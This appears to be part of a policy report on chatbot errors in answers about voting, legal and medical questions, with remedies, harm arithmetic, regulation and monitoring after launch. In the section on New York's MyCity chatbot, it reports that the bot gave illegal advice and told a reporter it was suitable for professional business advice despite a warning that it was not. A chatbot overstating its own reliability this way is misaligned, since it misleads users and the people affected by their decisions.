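Many products leave users to check answers themselves, and give them a link to an official source or a warning that the answer may be wrong. If a link accompanies the answer, instead of replacing it as Google's did, it protects only the people who use it.

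It is largely unknown how often people follow the links that chatbots provide, and the descriptions of ChatGPT's source links and Claude's banner include no figures. If 12 percent of answers were wrong or outdated and one voter in ten checked the official page, 10.8 percent of voters would still act on a bad answer. A link therefore does little unless a large share of users follow it or those who do are the ones with bad answers.

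The evidence from legal work on whether warnings help is anecdotal but not encouraging. Since its launch, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research has carried a notice that it "can occasionally produce inaccuracies" and that lawyers should do additional research. Demir cites a federal case from October 2026 in which a person who wrote several filings admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. Liu and colleagues cite lawyers who told courts that they had lacked the time to check, and rulings that describe people without lawyers as often unaware that AI can invent cases. These examples show that some people ignore or never take in a warning, but not how many, because the cases don't include filers who heeded one.

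A standard disclaimer appears on every answer, right or wrong, so it cannot help a user decide which ones to check. A warning that appears only when two models disagree, or when the cited page is from an earlier election, would be more useful. In its reply to Magesh and colleagues, Thomson Reuters acknowledged that products like its own could be more explicit about their specific limitations.

A company could test its links fairly cheaply by showing the banner to a random half of the users in a study and asking all of them to write down their registration deadline. If both groups got it wrong equally often, the banner would not be reducing errors, even if many people clicked on it.

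### Which remedy suits which cause

| Cause of error | Most suitable remedy | Evidence | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model lacks or cannot recall a rare fact | Retrieval | Accuracy on *Minecraft* questions rose from 24% to 69% | Misread pages and missing documents |
| The model guesses when unsure | A second model that must agree | Wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4% (Demir) | Errors that both models share, and more reviews |
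| The rule has changed or differs by place | Curated data with dates and jurisdictions | No test has isolated the effect | Details that the data leave out |
| The model does not search | A search for every factual question | Uncited voting answers were less often complete, though this does not prove the cause | Outdated pages |
| The search finds the wrong source | Filters for date and jurisdiction, then a check against the full text | With the right opinion supplied, models judged 81–97% of claims correctly (Demir and Canbaz) | Claims that the source does not address |
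| The question has a false premise | Retrieval, with an explicit check of the premise | GPT-5's results ranged from no unsupported claims to about three answers in ten (Das and colleagues) | Premises that sound plausible |
| A fact drops out of a long answer | A list of required facts for each topic, or a direct follow-up question | Direct questions brought out Utah's signature check far more often | Facts that nobody thought to list |
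| An invented or altered citation reaches a document | Citation-checking software and a person with database access | The software found 63–84% of errors (Liu and colleagues) | Wrong page numbers and false alarms |

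## Deciding whether a system should answer the public

None of these remedies removes every error, so a company, city or hospital that runs a chatbot still has to decide which questions the chatbot should answer. The decision depends on how much harm the errors cause, how many people act on them, and where those people would otherwise get their information.

### From simple questions to hard ones

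A common argument would settle the matter without any calculation.

1. The system gets some simple questions wrong.
2. A harder question demands everything that a simple one does, and more, so the system will get harder questions wrong at least as often.
3. Nobody should rely on a system for questions that it gets wrong that often.
4. Therefore nobody should rely on this system for harder questions.

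The studies of law, medicine and voting clearly show that models fail some simple questions, but a model that fails these may still answer harder ones correctly. For people, failing a simple question is usually a sign that they would fail harder ones. A pharmacist who didn't know the daily limit for acetaminophen would be alarming, because anyone who had learned the difficult parts of the subject would have learned that limit along the way. Models don't learn in that order. ChatGPT 3.5 did very well on pharmacology exam questions but also described a brand of insulin as a painkiller. What makes a question hard for a model, such as a rare or recently changed answer, has little to do with how hard people find it. A wrong polling place is therefore poor evidence about whether the same model can explain a clause in a lease.

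The argument does hold when the harder task depends on the simple fact. A letter demanding the return of a deposit is of little use if it cites the wrong legal limit. If a letter relies on five such facts and the model gets each one right 97 percent of the time, about 14 percent of letters will contain a mistake.

Because models perform unevenly, success on hard questions also doesn't prove that a system can answer simple ones. Developers are more likely to make this mistake than the opposite one, which is to assume that a system that fails simple questions will fail hard ones. Both mistakes rest on the false claim that questions people find harder are also harder for models. A bar exam score, for example, doesn't prove that a chatbot can handle tenants' questions.

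A stronger argument concerns only simple questions. People ask them in huge numbers, act on the answers directly and seldom check them, so errors do harm whatever else the model can do. OpenAI claims that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week, according to KALW (2026). Most of them are probably not asking simple factual questions. But if one in a hundred asked about a dose, and 1 percent of those answers were misleading, ChatGPT would give 23,000 misleading answers every week.

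The claim that people rarely check a chatbot's answers is the least certain part of the argument. Only 6 percent of the British chatbot users with legal disputes relied on the chatbot alone. But a dispute can last for months, which gives people many chances to ask someone else. They may not check a registration deadline, because the answer seems complete.

### Four steps to a decision

An operator can work through the decision in four steps, separately for each kind of question.

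- Set the harm of each type of error, relative to the harm of giving no answer.
- Estimate how many people will ask, and how many will act without checking.
- Estimate how the same people would fare without the chatbot.
- Choose between answering, answering with a source, referring the person to a source without answering, and withholding any response on the subject.

The harm is the hardest to quantify. Demir knew of no empirical estimate of how many needless reviews are as bad as one wrong citation, and tried ratios of 1, 5 and 10. Nobody can look up how harmful a lost vote is either, but an operator can work out which ratio would change the decision and judge whether it is plausible. For example, if an overdose is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary call to a pharmacist, a chatbot should state a maximum dose only when it is more than 99 percent likely to be right.

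The direction of an error matters as well as its type. A voter given a deadline a week too early will usually just hurry, but one given a deadline two days too late may miss it. An early date can also do harm if it has already passed when the voter asks. With some painkillers, too low a dose leaves a patient in pain, but too high a dose can destroy the liver. The answer key can record which direction is dangerous so that graders don't have to decide case by case.

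### 100,000 registration questions

Suppose 100,000 people ask a chatbot for their registration deadline. Call an answer misleading if it is wrong, outdated or incomplete in a way that could cost someone their registration, and assume that everyone who checks finds the right date. The number of people who act on a misleading answer is then

questions × share of misleading answers × (1 − share of users who check)

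| Misleading answers | 10% check | 50% check | 90% check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 500 | 100 |
| 6% | 5,400 | 3,000 | 600 |
| 12% | 10,800 | 6,000 | 1,200 |

The lower two rows are close to the rates researchers measured for voting questions in 2026. The left-hand column is probably the most realistic for outdated answers, because people rarely find them surprising enough to check. Many of the people in the table will still vote, since someone who asks in August and registers that evening still registers in time. If one in ten misses the deadline, the 5,400 falls to 540.

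Whether 5,400 is too many depends on the alternatives. The next table assumes that 6 percent of answers are misleading. It counts 1 for each person who acts on false information and one half for each person who gives up without finding the deadline, since some of them will register anyway. The percentages in the first column are invented for illustration.

| Response | Misled | Give up | Total harm |
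|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone (10% check) | 5,400 | 0 | 5,400 |
| Answer with a source (30% check) | 4,200 | 0 | 4,200 |
| Refer to the official page (10% give up, 2% of the rest misread it) | 1,800 | 10,000 | 6,800 |
| Withhold (20% give up, 3% of the rest find a wrong date elsewhere) | 2,400 | 20,000 | 12,400 |

On these assumptions, the chatbot should answer and show its source. Referral becomes the better choice once more than about 9.7 percent of answers are misleading. The decision depends largely on how many people give up when the chatbot sends them to the official page, which the studies of chatbots' accuracy don't measure. If only 2 percent gave up, the threshold would fall to about 4.2 percent, and referral would be the better choice with 6 percent of answers misleading.

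In this example, withholding an answer is never better than referring the user to a correct page, because providing a link has no downside. Withholding makes sense when there is no correct page to link to, or when the system can't reliably tell which questions it should refer.

An operator can also use different responses, from among the four, for different questions. The system can safely give the date of Election Day with a source. For a polling place, it should direct the voter to the official lookup tool unless it has the voter's address and current data. Referral may be best for questions about a rule that is before the courts. The operator needs to calculate the error rate separately for each language, since it may be acceptable in English but above the threshold in Spanish.

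### The same mistake for everyone

The totals above also don't show how the errors are distributed. Suppose 100 clerks each answer 1,000 callers, and each clerk has a 6 percent chance of having the wrong deadline. About 6,000 callers will hear the wrong deadline, give or take a few thousand. If one chatbot with the same error rate answers all 100,000 people, the average is still 6,000, but there is a 6 percent chance that everyone hears the wrong deadline and otherwise nobody does. The chatbot is the greater danger for an election, because giving 100,000 people the same wrong deadline could change the result, while scattered mistakes rarely would.

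Chatbots fall between these extremes, since their answers vary. *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law*, HackerNoon's repost of The Markup's investigation of a New York City chatbot, reports that a reporter asked the chatbot whether landlords had to accept housing vouchers and it correctly answered yes. Ten of the reporter's colleagues then asked the same question, and it answered no to all ten.

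When a system gives everyone the same wrong answer, the error is easier to find and fix than mistakes made by individual clerks. A tester can find it with a single question, and one correction reaches everybody, whereas somebody would have to track down each mistaken clerk.

### New York City's MyCity chatbot

The chatbot in that investigation was part of MyCity, an overhaul of the city's digital services. Mayor Eric Adams's administration launched the chatbot in October 2023 to help business owners with city rules. It ran on Microsoft's AI service, and the city promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages", according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024).

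In March 2024, The Markup and another newsroom, THE CITY, reported that New York City's chatbot gave illegal advice. It told employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips, shops they could refuse cash, and landlords they could turn away tenants with housing vouchers. It also failed to give the correct minimum wage. These are simple factual questions, and the city government was the authority on several of them. The reports document individual wrong answers but give no error rate.

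Adams kept the chatbot online and promised to fix it, while the city added a more prominent warning to the page, telling visitors to double-check the answers and not to use them as legal or professional advice. When The Markup then asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it answered yes. A few weeks earlier, Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small business, had told a panel that government could not risk losing people's trust "even one time".

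The city later improved some answers and seems to have narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would take (The Markup, *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot*, 2026). In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and listed it as a possible budget saving of around half a million dollars. By February 4 the city had taken it down and was directing visitors to its main website. The stated reason for the shutdown, which came 22 months after the first report, was to save money.

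In October 2026 Mamdani's administration proposed a rule for businesses that use automated customer service (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*). The rule, still a proposal, would require businesses to disclose that they use a chatbot, let customers talk to a person instead, and avoid giving irrelevant or incorrect information.

### The case for access

Many people who ask a chatbot about the law have nobody better to ask. Lou and Shin report that 27 percent of US federal civil cases from 2000 to 2019 had at least one party without a lawyer, and the share in state courts is far higher. People without lawyers tend to have low incomes and problems such as eviction or unpaid wages, yet courts expect them to be able to draft legal documents and identify the relevant doctrine. In one experiment with a mock online court, retired judges who didn't know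 who had written each claim rated lay people's claims lower overall than lawyers' claims based on the same facts. A chatbot that explained which facts matter could narrow that gap.

The harm from refusing to answer also goes unrecorded. Charlotin's database lists thousands of filings with hallucinated material, but nobody keeps a database of tenants who lost their homes because they never learned that they could contest an eviction. A fair evaluation compares the chatbot with the help these people have now, which is often none.

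*The FDA's Hands-Off Approach to Medical AI Is a Win* (2026), an opinion piece in Reason, makes a similar argument about medicine. It argues that consumers want diagnostic information and can already get a second opinion on their lab results from ChatGPT. It also quotes an estimate that wider use of AI could cut US health spending by $200 to $360 billion a year, but that estimate covers AI throughout health care, so it doesn't show how much chatbots would save.

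Lou and Shin give the best reply, which is that people without lawyers write the prompts most likely to produce errors and are the least able to notice an error, particularly when the answer agrees with what they already believed. They also predict, but do not show, that better models could widen the gap between rich and poor litigants, because lawyers know what to put in a prompt.

Another reply to the access argument is that simple factual questions usually have a free, authoritative source. An election office will give anyone the deadline, and the maximum dose is on the packet. The argument is therefore strongest for explaining and drafting, and weaker for dates and doses. It is somewhat stronger for dates and doses when the official page is hard to understand or exists only in English, or when the office is closed.

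### The case for restraint

Lawyers and doctors need a license to advise the public, and they can lose it after a serious mistake. An operator can offer a chatbot to millions of people with a disclaimer instead of a license. NYU Tandon's *NYC’s AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* reports that when New York left its chatbot online, Julia Stoyanovich, a professor at New York University, called the decision "reckless and irresponsible" and objected that the city was releasing unproven software without oversight.

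*Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (Petrie-Flom Center, 2026) argues that a chatbot drawing on someone's own health records produces answers that look like medical judgment, unlike a general WebMD page. It adds that people who can't easily afford a doctor have a strong reason to believe an answer that lets them stay home.

The MyCity errors suggest another argument for restraint. Employers asked the chatbot about tips and landlords asked about vouchers, but the wrong answers would have harmed the workers who were owed the tips and the tenants who needed the vouchers. Those workers and tenants had never used the chatbot or read its disclaimer, so giving users access to information can't justify the harm to them.

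Releasing a system early and improving it through use works when people notice its errors quickly and the errors do little harm. Ingrid Lewis-Martin, Adams's chief adviser, defended the chatbot by comparing it to MapQuest, whose early directions were often bad. But a driver discovers a wrong turn within minutes, while an employer who wrongly keeps workers' tips may learn of the mistake from a lawsuit. When errors are harder to notice or more harmful, an operator can learn the same things by testing the system before launch.

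If a city takes its chatbot down, some people will put the same questions to a general chatbot that the city can't correct, and others will give up. The evidence for withholding chatbots is also weaker than it can appear. The Petrie-Flom Center's article says that chatbots give misleading medical advice nearly 50 percent of the time, but that figure appears to come from Tiller and colleagues' audit, which used prompts designed to strain old models.

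### Rules for court filings

Courts have mostly made whoever files a document responsible for checking it, rather than regulating the chatbots. Demir summarizes the US rules as of autumn 2026. California requires its courts to adopt policies on generative AI that address hallucinated output. The State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. Texas has proposed requiring anyone who signs a filing to vouch that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. Appeals courts already punish unverified citations with fees, fines and referrals to the bar.

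When Demir consulted Charlotin's database, it listed 2,203 matters, and in 933 of them (42 percent) someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support. A rule that required filers only to confirm that a case exists would miss those errors. The California and Texas proposals would both require more than that. But the California bar's proposal would bind only lawyers, and most of the people in the database represent themselves. The Texas proposal covers everyone who signs a filing, though signing won't help someone who can't tell whether a holding is right.

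### Health chatbots and the FDA

Under US law, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said the product was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Commercial chatbots are currently outside the Food and Drug Administration's oversight, according to MedTech Dive.

The Petrie-Flom Center's article argues that ChatGPT Health is a medical device regardless of its disclaimer. The FDA may infer a maker's intent from a product's design and how customers use it, as well as from its advertising. OpenAI knows that people ask about symptoms, and the article contends that the lack of safeguards against this is a design choice. Inferring intent from missing safeguards is debatable, since search engines also let people look up their symptoms.

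In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The paper rates risk on two scales, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). One runs from giving information to acting autonomously, and the other measures the consequences of relying on a wrong output. An answer about a maximum dose would be low on the first scale and high on the second. The paper doesn't specify how much evidence that combination would require, or which chatbots count as devices. It does suggest that tools for patients may need tighter controls than tools for clinicians, because patients are less likely to recognize an error (Applied Clinical Trials, *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026).

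The paper is not even draft guidance, and Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years. Comments closed on October 19, and the agency received more than 500, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing health care providers want the FDA to hold developers responsible for safety and performance because, they say, developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools.

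In December 2025, the FDA cleared a diabetes app called UpDoc in the same category as dose calculators. The app talks with patients about adjusting their insulin under a plan their doctor sets. According to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, a fixed algorithm calculates the dose and a language model handles only the conversation. But a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the agency had not yet authorized any generative AI device. The two accounts may differ because the part of the app that makes the medical decision is not generative. The same design would suit many simple factual questions. The date or dose would come from a maintained table, and the model would supply only the explanation.

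### European law

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software and AI, and applies to products that reach the market after December 8, 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, including psychological harm, whether or not they were at fault, as Inside Privacy explains. Older products stay under the old rules, but a substantial update can bring them under the new ones, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Developers update chatbots every few months, so this provision could matter a good deal. Courts will have to decide when a wrong answer amounts to a defect. A claim for an injury from a wrong dose looks much easier to make than one for a missed vote.

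The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for many high-risk systems through an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, National Law Review reports. The duties now start on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and on August 2, 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates* (2026).

### Usage policies and lawsuits

Developers' usage policies mainly restrict what customers do. OpenAI's October 2025 policy prohibits using its products to give tailored legal or medical advice without a licensed professional's involvement. This restricts a company building an automated law firm, but ChatGPT itself still answers health questions. On elections, OpenAI prohibits users from interfering with a vote or discouraging people from taking part. It describes election officials as the authority on voting rules, and neither its election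 policy nor its policy on professional advice guarantees accurate answers.

The clearest ruling on a chatbot's wrong answer to a simple factual question came from a Canadian small-claims case. Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, which the airline's policy did not allow. In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay him about 812 Canadian dollars. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal held that a customer had no reason to trust one part of the website over another. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but an operator who plans to link to sources should not assume that a link transfers responsibility for a wrong answer to the user.

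The larger American lawsuits concern harms other than a wrong date or dose. About a dozen cases over ChatGPT's role in suicides and mental health crises are now before a single court in San Francisco, according to Steptoe. In May 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character.AI for practicing medicine without a license, alleging that its chatbots posed as psychiatrists and that one supplied an invalid license number. These cases may show how far courts will treat a chatbot as a product or a professional.

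### After launch

A test before launch covers one version of a model under one set of rules, and both will change. An operator who builds on another company's model may not know when it changes. In its paper, the FDA asks how device makers could detect such updates, and suggests contract terms and technical controls. The operator needs to keep testing the system after launch, whatever the contract provides.

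- Ask a fixed set of critical questions every day and after every known update, in each language. These should include deadlines, maximum doses and emergency numbers.
- Have a person grade a random sample of real answers each week.
- Record how many people asked each question, which pages the system cited and how often users opened them.
- Give users a way to report a mistake to a person, and log what happens to each report.

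The operator should decide before launch what would make it withdraw the system, when nobody has yet had to defend the product. After even one confirmed error on a critical question, it should switch that subject to referral the same day, because everyone who asks may be getting the same wrong answer.

The threshold for the overall rate of misleading answers should be one that chance alone will rarely cross. Suppose that 3 percent of answers are normally misleading, that referral becomes the better choice at 9.7 percent, and that graders read 300 answers a week. It would be sensible to stop answering if 18 or more of those are misleading. That would happen in fewer than one week in a hundred if the true rate stayed at 3 percent, and graders would catch a rise to 9.7 percent in the first week about 99 percent of the time. Both probabilities assume that the answers are independent.

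The threshold should be lower in the last weeks before an election because there is less time to correct a mistake. Where privacy rules allow, the operator should also be able to contact people who received a wrong answer, since fixing the chatbot does not help someone who has already written down the wrong date.

Someone outside the team that built the system should have the power to switch it off. New York's council passed a law in 2025 creating an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to assess the risks of city agencies' algorithms and handle complaints from the public. The city was supposed to set up the office by June 2026 and budgeted $1.4 million for six employees. In July, City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) found no sign that it existed.
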